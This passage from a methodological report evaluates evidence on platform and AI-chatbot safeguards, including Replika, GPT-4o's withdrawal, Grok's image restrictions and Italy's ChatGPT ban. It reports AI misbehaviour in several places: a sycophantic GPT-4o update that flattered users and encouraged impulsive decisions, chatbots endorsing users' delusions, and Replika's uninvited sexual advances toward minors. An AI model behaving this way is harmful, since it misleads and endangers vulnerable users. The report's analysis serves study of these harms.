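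Enforcement has since begun. The Federal Trade Commission, which oversees the removal duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that in June the government seized the domain names of two sites that hosted sexual deepfakes of famous women. Victims can now report a platform to the Commission if it misses the 48-hour deadline, according to a Commission article reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

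These actions show that the government is using the law, but they don't measure its effect. Seizing a domain name takes a site offline at that address, but the images may survive on other servers. Website A already used several mirror addresses and registrars. Researchers could also make use of differences between the three sites. Website B appears to comply with most removal requests, while Website A seems to ignore them. If the removal duty works mainly where sites obey it, deepfake posts should become rarer on sites like B after May 2026. If posters simply move, posts should rise on sites like A at the same time.

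### Sex-advertising sites and harm offline

Counting posts on more sites would give a better estimate of displacement, but it would not measure the harm to people. Researchers came closer to measuring that harm after Congress passed two earlier bills, FOSTA and SESTA, in 2018 to combat sex trafficking. Two weeks later, two large sites for sex advertisements had stopped operating. As with the deepfake bill, the new law and the loss of major sites came at almost the same time.

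Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) studied the effects of the bills and the closures in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's summary of the findings, there was no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, there were significantly more sex advertisements, and more people visited offshore sites beyond the reach of American law.

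The advertisements are evidence of displacement, and offline outcomes such as arrests and violence help to show whether it mattered. A move to an offshore site would not hide changes in these outcomes. If the closures had greatly reduced prostitution or made women much safer, the figures for arrests and violence should have shown it.

Offline records are also imperfect measures of harm. Arrests depend on what the police do as well as on how much prostitution there is. If officers had used the advertisements to find cases, the closures could have lowered arrests without reducing the trade. Many victims of violence never go to the police. The closures may also have improved safety by shrinking the trade while reducing it by making it harder for sex workers to check clients in advance, so a study could find no overall change even if both effects occurred.

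The number of removal requests is an unreliable measure of harm from deepfakes. The Act requires platforms to give victims a way to make these requests, so the number could rise even as abuse fell. Regular surveys asking people whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of them would avoid this problem and cover every site at once, though they would miss victims who never find out.

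## Randomised trials on platforms and how they compare with natural experiments

The studies of NetzDG, Parler and the deepfake forums each left open some other explanation for the change they measured. Random assignment rules out most such explanations, and researchers have run several randomised trials on social media, some with the company's help and some without. AI companies also run randomised trials, usually as A/B tests, in which they give some users a new version of a product and compare them with the rest. But a trial can measure the wrong outcome, or take place under conditions that no longer hold once everyone has the change.

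### What random assignment adds

Suppose the company in the invented example gives its crisis line panel to 1,000 of 2,000 users, chosen at random. News stories, the season and new models then affect both groups alike. Researchers don't have to assume parallel trends, because random assignment makes the trends parallel on average. Chance can still put unhappier people in one group, but researchers can calculate how much that is likely to matter:

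standard error = √( s(1)²/n(1) + s(0)²/n(0) )

Here n(1) and n(0) are the numbers of users with and without the panel, and s(1) and s(0) are the standard deviations of their distress scores. If both standard deviations are 5 points, the standard error is about 0.22. An estimated fall of 1.5 points then has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.9. Andres and Slivko could not have used a formula of this kind to calculate how much a change of government in Vienna had altered Austrian tweets.

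The calculation doesn't cover users who drop out, users who influence each other, or a questionnaire that misses the harm in question.

### Reporting hateful tweets

Researchers outside Twitter can randomise which tweets they report, even though they can't randomise which ones Twitter deletes. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, randomly chose which hateful tweets to report, and Twitter was more likely to remove the reported ones. Reporting had no detectable effect on how active the tweets' authors were or on whether they posted hate again. But when a hateful tweet attacked someone in a reply, reporting it increased the time that person spent on Twitter by 13 minutes a week, or 13 percent, according to ProMarket's *The economics of content moderation on social media* (2022).

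The result for authors seems to conflict with the Facebook study, in which deleting a comment halved the number of its author's comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week. Both could be right, because Twitter doesn't remove every reported tweet. If a report raised the chance of removal by 10 percentage points, and removal halved the hate an author later wrote, reporting tweets would reduce their authors' later hate by only about 5 percent on average, which a trial could easily miss.

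It is also unclear whether the extra 13 minutes made anyone better off. A second experiment changed people's beliefs about how much content platforms remove. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), this did not change their willingness to take a break from social media, a measure of how much they valued it.

### Hiding toxic posts from readers

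Deleting a post affects its author as well as its readers. To isolate the effect on readers, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from 391 of them without telling them. It used a low threshold, hiding any post or comment that about three in ten human raters would call toxic. Over six weeks it hid about 7 percent of the posts and comments these users would otherwise have been shown, and the average toxicity of what they saw was 73 percent lower than in the control group.

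| Outcome | Effect | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day | −9% |
| Time on YouTube | −0.6 minutes a day | −7% |
| Time on Twitter | −0.4 minutes a day (not significant) | −1% |
| Time on 38 other sites | +1.8 minutes a day | +22% |
| Toxicity of users' own Facebook posts | −0.011 | −30% |
| Toxicity of users' own tweets | −0.019 | −25% |

The extension did not alter or hide anything the participants wrote, so the last two rows show a change in their behaviour. They may have become calmer, or just had fewer insults to answer. They also spent less time on the three sites and used much of the freed time on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

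The evidence that people engaged less with the sites is weaker than the evidence that they wrote less toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues assigned people individually, so standard errors would usually be calculated by person. When they did this as a check, the overall fall in engagement was significant only at the 10 percent level, while the fall in the toxicity of users' own posts remained significant at 5 percent. The extension also didn't work on phones, where participants did about 40 percent of their Twitter browsing. Only about half the participants answered the final survey, which found no significant effect on their wellbeing but could have missed a modest one.

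Time spent on a platform is a poor measure of harm. Removing hate speech made its targets spend more time on Twitter, while hiding toxic posts from ordinary readers made them spend less time on Facebook. These findings are compatible because being attacked is different from watching others argue. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for doing so.

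### Meta's election experiments

Academics and Meta researchers ran a set of larger trials around the 2020 American election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 consenting Facebook users from September 24 to December 23. For a random half, Facebook pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. These sources made up 36.2 percent of views in the treated group and 53.7 percent in the control group. The treated users also saw about a quarter less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation.

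Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

Other trials in the project had similar results. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. It also reduced people's knowledge of the news and did not significantly affect polarization. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), cutting exposure to such sources by about 70 percent had no measurable effect on the outcomes the researchers had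 registered in advance, even among people who had previously seen the most content from them. These trials suggest that a safeguard should not be judged by exposure alone, because a large drop in exposure may have little effect on people's beliefs.

The results do not apply to every change to a feed. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a later trial on X with 1,256 users. Researchers targeted posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties, and this did change participants' political hostility. This treatment was narrower than pushing down everything from like-minded friends, most of which is not about politics.

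### The dispute over the chronological feed

Guess and colleagues ran the most disputed of the Meta trials. They replaced the ranked feed, in which an algorithm chooses the order of posts, with one that showed the newest posts first. Users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on sites such as TikTok and YouTube (Fortune, 2023), but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so Facebook's algorithm appeared to protect users from misinformation.

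In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during the trial, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate Meta dataset, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower from election day, November 3, until early March. Guess and colleagues may therefore have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

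*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the original team stood by its results and replied that it had already warned against simple readings of them. The team had also acknowledged in its paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a fair defence of the comparison itself, because both groups were studied over the same weeks. The trial still measures the effect of getting a chronological feed instead of that autumn's ranked feed, but it doesn't show how the chronological feed would compare with Facebook's ranked feed in an ordinary month.

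A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59.1, a gap of 41 percent. If the changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 percent throughout the trial, that share would have been about 78 without them (59.1 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22 percent. But the trial began 40 days before the election. If the changes applied only to the remaining 51 days, the gap without them would have been about 32 percent. In either case, the ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

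Even this may overstate the correction, because the 24 percent is a before-and-after figure from a period when the news changed a great deal. The two studies also used different measures: Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with repeated misinformation reports.

Researchers could settle much of this if they had the dates of all Facebook's measures. They could then check whether the gap between the two groups in the trial widened when a measure began and narrowed when it ended. Investigators for a congressional committee obtained a full list with dates, but the public knows the details of only twelve measures, from a leaked memo. One of the twelve demoted posts that matched keywords about voter fraud. Facebook switched it off on November 30 and on again after January 6.

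Even a randomised trial therefore needs a dated log of everything else the company changes. Nyhan and colleagues give a small example of good practice by reporting a server fault that weakened their treatment on November 2 and 3. Other changes during the trial would be at least as large a problem for a chatbot. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, so a three-month trial of a ChatGPT safeguard would probably have overlapped with at least one.

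### Why a trial and a natural experiment can disagree

In the browser trial, people's own posts became 25 to 30 percent less toxic, while NetzDG lowered the toxicity of far-right tweets about refugees and migration by about 5 percent. The treatments were very different, since the extension hid anything mildly toxic and the law covered illegal posts that someone had reported.

The results could differ even if the treatment were the same, because changing what a few people see can have a different effect from changing what everyone on a platform sees. Suppose each user writes 6 hateful posts a month regardless of what they see, plus 0.4 for every hateful post in their feed. Suppose also that an unfiltered feed contains as many hateful posts as the average user writes. Without a filter, everyone writes 10 and sees 10, since 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. Now suppose a filter removes half the hateful posts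 from some or all feeds.

| Who has the filter | Hateful posts in a filtered feed | Hateful posts that its user writes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| One user | 5 | 8 |
| Everyone | 3.75 | 7.5 |

A trial that gave the filter to a few users would show a 20 percent fall in the hate they write, but the fall would be 25 percent if everyone had the filter, because other people would also be writing less hate. In a large trial, the control group would also see the treated users' milder posts. Companies can reduce this spillover by randomising whole communities that have little contact with each other, but they then have far fewer units to compare.

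Other reactions could make the effect of a platform-wide filter smaller than the trial suggests. In the trial, only 391 people stopped seeing some of the toxic posts, which gave authors no reason to change their writing. If Twitter hid toxic posts from everyone, authors would lose much of their audience and might switch to coded language or move to another site. A study of a law includes the effects of such reactions, but also those of everything else that happened in the country.

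The effect of changing a feed can also depend on which feed people used before. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off.

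This may be why the Meta trial of the chronological feed found no change in attitudes, since its participants had already used the ranked feed for years. This explanation is uncertain because the X users had chosen their original setting themselves, so the two groups may have reacted differently for other reasons. Still, taking a feature away from long-time users may not reveal how it affected them when they first got it. For instance, a safeguard against emotional reliance on a chatbot might help newcomers a good deal but do little for people already attached to the chatbot, and a trial that mixed the two groups could miss the benefit.

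### A favourable test of a sycophantic model

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI had first run an A/B test of the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that such tests give a new model to a small number of users and track their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how much they use the product. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' reactions.

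Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the comparison was faulty. Users probably preferred the new model, since people often enjoy flattery, but their approval was a poor measure of whether the model was good for them. A larger test would have produced the same result with a narrower confidence interval.

Judging this update partly by user approval was a particularly bad choice because OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn approval. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. To detect the problem, it would have needed an outcome that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether users later regretted a decision they had discussed with the model.

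OpenAI completed the release within two days, which left almost nobody on the old model to serve as a comparison group. If it had kept a random holdout group on the old model, who in this case would have been better off than those who got the new one, it could have asked both groups about their decisions and mood some weeks later.

### Is it right to withhold a safeguard?

A holdout group is harder to defend when the change is a safeguard, because the company would be withholding a protection it could give people, possibly without their knowledge. At the rate OpenAI estimated in October 2025, a holdout group of one million would include about 1,500 people each week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one of them died, the company would have chosen that person at random to go without the safeguard.

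This objection is decisive if the company already has good evidence that the safeguard works. Medical researchers generally accept randomised trials only when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Many safeguards meet this condition. A refusal may protect a user or drive them to a worse chatbot, and a warning may calm someone or make them feel dismissed. If nobody runs a trial, a company could keep a harmful safeguard in place for all its users for years. But a company also has a reason to call an expensive safeguard unproven, so outsiders should help judge whether the uncertainty is real.

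Companies also routinely withhold safeguards when they release them in stages. Suppose a company with 100 million users adds 10 million of them each week. By the time everyone has the safeguard, users have spent a combined 450 million weeks without it. If the company can't go faster, randomising the order creates a fair comparison without leaving more people unprotected. If it can release the safeguard to everyone at once, even a small holdout group adds risk, although far less than the slow release. Keeping 1 percent of users out for ten weeks means a combined 10 million weeks without the safeguard.

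People may also judge the same experiment differently depending on its name. A pilot that gives a safeguard to 1 percent of users sounds cautious, while a holdout that withholds it from 1 percent sounds callous, even though the pilot leaves 99 percent of users without the safeguard. The two designs give about equally precise estimates.

Randomising the order of a staged rollout is harder to justify when a company wants to protect the most vulnerable users first, because some teenagers would have to wait behind adults who need the safeguard less. The company could give the safeguard to all teenagers immediately and randomise only the adults, but it would then learn little about the effect on teenagers.

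In the Meta trials, Nyhan and colleagues obtained informed consent and let people withdraw. They also planned to end the intervention before the election if measures of people's welfare changed much more than expected. Requiring consent skewed the sample, because the volunteers used Facebook more than the average user, and the researchers had to reweight their answers. People in crisis may be especially unlikely to volunteer for a chatbot trial. A stopping rule works only if harm appears quickly and often enough for researchers to notice.

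For some safeguards, a holdout group would be neither acceptable nor useful. With a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, a single failure could kill many people, and a trial would almost certainly end with no attacks in either group.

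## What changes to AI products have shown so far

Outside researchers can't keep a holdout group on a company's chatbot, but they can study changes that companies and governments have already made, using public data such as social media posts, app reviews and code. Several such changes since 2023 have limited what an AI product does or who can use it. Studies of them show a good deal about how users reacted to losing features or access, but very little about whether the changes protected anyone.

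### Replika and the end of erotic roleplay

Replika is a companion app where each user builds a lasting relationship with one chatbot. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Chatbots that used to flirt with users now suggested changing the subject. On March 24, the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February 1.

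*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used language models to label the mood of each one.

| Reddit posts per day | Before the removal | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts as a share of all posts | 25% | 38% |

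Posts containing phrases associated with mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63 (from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of all posts). The researchers checked for a seasonal pattern by looking at the same weeks of 2022, when the average daily share of negative posts fell by 1 percentage point. In 2023 it rose by 11 points, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a 12-point increase.

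The removal clearly upset many people in these communities. The figures can't show how it affected the average Replika user, because the number of posts quadrupled and anger leads people to post. If users who were already unhappy had become more likely to post, the share of negative posts would have risen even if nobody's mood had changed. Comparing only people who posted both before and after the removal would have reduced this problem.

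The content of the posts is better evidence that the removal was the cause. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, and in 60 the writer connected it to changes in their Replika.

De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data can't establish causation, so they also ran experiments. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their chatbot. Those who imagined that it had turned cold scored an average of 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. An option to return to the old version lowered the average for a cold chatbot to 39. In another experiment, with 302 users, even improvements caused some mourning. The average was 14 with no change, 21 when the chatbot became better at language, and 40 when it became able to love hundreds of other users at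 once.

Random assignment makes these comparisons fair, but the participants were reacting to an imagined loss, and people are often poor at predicting how long a loss will upset them. The mourning scores also don't measure illness.

A more serious gap is that the study measured only the restriction's harms. The Italian authority acted to protect minors. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes Replika users' complaints about uninvited sexual behaviour from the chatbot, including reports that it continued after users said they were minors. If the removal ended such conversations, the people who benefited had little reason to post about it in a forum for devoted users. The study is therefore good evidence that a restriction can hurt people, but it can't show whether this one did more harm than good.

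The case may also be unusual. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual roleplay was the main topic of less than 8 percent of posts about relationships in AI companion communities, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. Users may avoid writing about sex in public, so these figures don't show how many would notice such a filter.

Replika's decision to restore erotic roleplay offered a better comparison. People who joined in the last days of January had probably chosen the app for much the same reasons as people who joined on February 1 or 2. Both groups lost the feature on February 3, but only the January group got it back in March. Comparing them would be a regression discontinuity with the sign-up date as the score. Reddit posts don't show when someone signed up, so a researcher would need the company's records. Even then, two days of sign-ups may be too few.

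### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) lists OpenAI's January 29, 2026 announcement that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a better model rather than as a safeguard. But GPT-4o had become sycophantic after an update in April 2025, and replacing a model can change how a chatbot treats vulnerable users.

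*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X that used the #Keep4o hashtag over nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work, and 6 percent did both. Posts that described the switch to GPT-5 as forced on users were more likely to protest in terms of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four each, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use a protest hashtag. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

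*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) calls the withdrawal of GPT-4o a natural experiment and compares reactions in Japanese and English. In 150 posts from the first 48 hours, 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones expressed emotional attachment. Naito attributes the gap to culture.

Both groups lost GPT-4o at the same time, so this is not a natural experiment of the kind used in the NetzDG studies. Comparing the groups can show that Japanese and English posts differed, but not how the withdrawal affected either group. Japanese users may already have written more warmly about the model before the withdrawal. Collecting posts from before August would allow a difference-in-differences comparison, but that would show only how much more one group changed than the other. Estimating the effect of the withdrawal would require a similar group that kept GPT-4o.

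Naito limited the study to 48 hours because OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without publishing version numbers. After a few weeks, nobody outside the company could have known which model people were reacting to. Every study of a deployed chatbot has this problem, and a short study can avoid it only by not measuring lasting effects.

### Had the newer models become less empathetic?

Many protesters described GPT-4o's successors as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations, including one with a suicidal user and one with a lonely retiree. Each model went through every script five times, and a language model graded the 2,100 replies.

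| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the newer models were significantly better at recognising a crisis and worse at avoiding risky advice. The gap was especially large in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis dropped to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

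Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misjudged what had changed, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on crises. All three models scored close to 9 out of 10 on empathy, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The grading software comes from the first author's company, and nobody compared its scores with those of human experts. If the software gives high marks for standard expressions of sympathy, it could miss a difference in tone that a regular user would notice.

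The test also left out much of what people lost. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the main GPT-5, so it may not resemble the model many protesters received. The scripted users wrote the same messages whatever the model replied, so a warmer model could not lead them to say more. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable and so produced more memorable moments of understanding. But its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied the most.

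The protests and the test results are compatible, because the change may have distressed people who were attached to GPT-4o and also helped ChatGPT recognise more crises. Some users may have felt both effects, since a lonely person can be both attached to a chatbot and at risk of a crisis. None of these studies followed users to see how they fared, so we don't know which effect was larger.

### Grok's restrictions in January 2026

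Users of X can publicly ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create or edit images. In December 2025, growing numbers of people used it to undress women in photographs. The nonprofit AI Forensics sampled 20,000 of Grok's images from December 25 to January 1. Its report *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) states that 53 percent showed people in minimal attire, and that the share had fallen below 10 percent by January 13 and 14.

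At least two changes could explain the fall. On January 9, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. On January 15, according to AI Forensics' timeline, it announced that it had taken measures to stop Grok from making intimate images of people. The second sample came before this announcement, so the measures can explain the fall only if X introduced them before announcing them, which is possible because X said they were already in place.

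A rough calculation shows how much the paywall could have done. Verified users, most of whom pay for X, accounted for 22 percent of the images before January 9 and almost all of them afterwards. Suppose these users asked for the same kinds of images throughout. The share among them would then have been below 10 percent from the start. To bring the overall share to 53 percent, it must have been at least 65 percent among everyone else:

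0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%

Such a large gap between paying and non-paying users seems unlikely, so the paywall probably explains only part of the fall. AI Forensics could test this by splitting its first sample by verification status.

Publicity could also have contributed. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and Musk warned the next day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On January 12, Britain's regulator began an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Some users may have stopped because their requests were public and investigators could trace them. The first sample also came from the height of a craze that might have faded without any restriction. Nobody can separate these causes using the two percentages alone, because they cover only one platform and there is no comparison group.

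The number of Grok images on X showing minimal attire almost certainly fell along with their share. The brief doesn't give the total number of images made after the changes. But Grok's total output on X would have had to grow more than fivefold within two weeks for the number showing minimal attire to rise, which is hard to believe after a paywall.

What happened outside X is much less clear. People could still use Grok through its own website and app, where AI Forensics found far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. If people moved from the public chatbot to the private app, the samples from X would show an improvement even though the abuse continued. Displacement between sites was also a possibility in the study of deepfake forums, but here one company owned both services and could have checked whether the people who stopped making these images on X began to use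 the app more.

A private image may do less harm than one posted beneath the victim's own photograph, where friends and strangers can see it. The restrictions could therefore have reduced humiliation even if people made as many images as before.

### Why the later figure does not continue the trend

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public conversations with Grok on X from February 19 to March 27, 2026. Of 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, they judged that 1,526 (3.05 percent) contained an intimate image of a real person that the user had requested. The figure is 2.94 percent without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person shown.

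The two teams counted different things, so the three figures, 53 percent, under 10 percent and 3 percent, do not establish a steady decline.

| | AI Forensics | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One image | One conversation in which Grok made an image |
| What counts | A person in minimal attire | A user asks for a sexualised image of a real person, and Grok makes it |

Only the first definition could include an invented character in a swimsuit, and only the second includes a fully dressed woman whom Grok has placed in a sexual pose. The share under Fontana and colleagues' definition could have been well below 53 percent in December, so abuse may have fallen by much less than the figures suggest. It may even have risen after mid-January. Applying one definition to both sets of images would show whether abuse fell and by how much.

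The 3 percent figure is also uncertain. Another 1,436 conversations had images that the researchers could no longer retrieve, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Abusive images are probably more common among those. If all of them were abusive, the share would be 5.8 percent. Three researchers who labelled the same 200 conversations also did not always agree on what counted as intimate.

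The daily share rose and fell over the five weeks, but the abuse persisted. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the total. Banning the most active users might therefore remove a good part of the abuse from X, though they could open new accounts or move to the app.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban four weeks later. Other European countries kept access, so economists had a natural comparison group. They measured the work of software developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, because it keeps a public record of who did what and when.

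*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, which banned ChatGPT, and in Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of the ban, the chance of producing any output on a given day rose by about 10 percent among less experienced developers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later. Experienced developers' output barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code.

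Their regression also shows where this effect comes from.

| Less experienced developers | Change in the chance of producing output on a given day |
|---|---|
| Italy | +0.5 points |
| Austria, France and Spain | −1.9 points |
| Difference | +2.4 points |

Italian developers' activity hardly changed. Most of the estimated effect comes from a drop in the other countries, possibly because the ban's first working days were in the week before Easter. Many schools and universities in Spain and Austria close for that whole week, while most Italian schools close later in the week. Newer accounts probably belong to students more often, which would explain why the effect appeared in those accounts and not among experienced developers.

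Kreitmeir and Raschky ran a placebo test on activities that don't involve ChatGPT, such as creating a wiki page, and concluded that seasonal factors were unlikely to explain the result. But these activities are rare, so the test could easily miss the effect of a holiday. Comparing the weeks around Easter in 2022 would be more informative.

Their first draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), gave a different impression. It reported that releases (finished versions of software) became about 50 percent less likely in the first two working days and then recovered. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity did not measurably change. On an average day only 2.4 percent of these developers published a release, so the drop was about 1.2 percentage points.

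A third estimate covers a longer period. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4 percent and the learning of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6 percent. Less experienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

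The estimates may disagree partly because the effect changed after the first days. A beginner might finish more small tasks at first without the distraction, then get stuck on a harder problem. The longer study deserves somewhat more weight, because a single holiday week affects it less. But all three estimates rely on one affected country, Italy, so another event there that spring could have influenced any of them.

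Many Italians also got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and stayed high for several days. Use of one part of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 9 percent over the week. The estimates therefore measure the effect of the ban rather than the effect of losing access to ChatGPT. If half of the Italian users had kept their access, the effect of losing it would be about twice the estimate.

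Developers may have been less likely than others to use such tools, because many employers forbid them on work computers. Someone who wants a chatbot for a scam doesn't face that rule and has a stronger motive, so people might evade a regional restriction on harmful uses more often than they evaded this ban. None of the three papers measured whether the ban protected anyone's privacy, which was its purpose. Economists studied programming because GitHub makes it easy to measure, and no similar public record exists for most of the harms that safeguards address.

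### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI lets people talk to millions of characters that other users have created. On November 25, 2025, after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides, the company stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations.

*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) is the largest study of changes to the app, but its data end two months before this change, so it can't evaluate it. The study matched 210,840 reviews from Google's app store to the version of the app current when each reviewer wrote. Average ratings rose and fell from version to version, and the falls were often larger than the rises. People who gave one or two stars complained mostly about content filters, login problems, advertising, technical faults and worse conversations. A few warned of addiction or damage to their mental health.

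Munira and Manikonda called a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars, which is roughly the average size of the change between versions. Chance alone can produce a gap that large when a version has few reviews. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and two versions have 25 reviews each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.42 stars. Companies can also change a chatbot's model or filters on their servers without releasing a new app version, so the study may attribute some reactions to the wrong change.

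Ratings would be a questionable measure of a safeguard even with perfect timing. A teenager may give an app one star because its filter protects them from sexual content. The complaints about addiction show the opposite problem, since users can find an app harmful because they enjoy it so much.

No published study seems to have examined where teenagers went after November 2025 or how they fared. The available evidence consists of individual accounts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users described age restrictions on companion apps as taking away something that helped them cope. They could support stronger protection for minors and still object to a sudden, complete cut-off, and they asked for time to adjust and for alternatives.

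Some teenagers may not have left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the platform's age checks as weak and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still got in. Anyone who gave a false date of birth would count as an adult in the company's records. Those records could therefore show a sharp fall in use by minors even if some of the same teenagers were still talking to the same characters, now without the protections meant for their age.

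### Reports of delusions and other harm

The 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* describe harm more directly than anything measured in the studies of Replika or GPT-4o. A support group collected them between August 2025 and February 2026, 95 from people who had used a chatbot and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew a user. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Four of the second-hand reports described a suicide.

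The content of the reports depends heavily on who wrote them. Social isolation was 54 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones. People having a delusion may not recognise it or notice that they have withdrawn from others, while relatives may report only the most alarming cases. The clinicians also found delusions hard to judge from short written accounts, and they disagreed on about three in ten reports before settling their differences.

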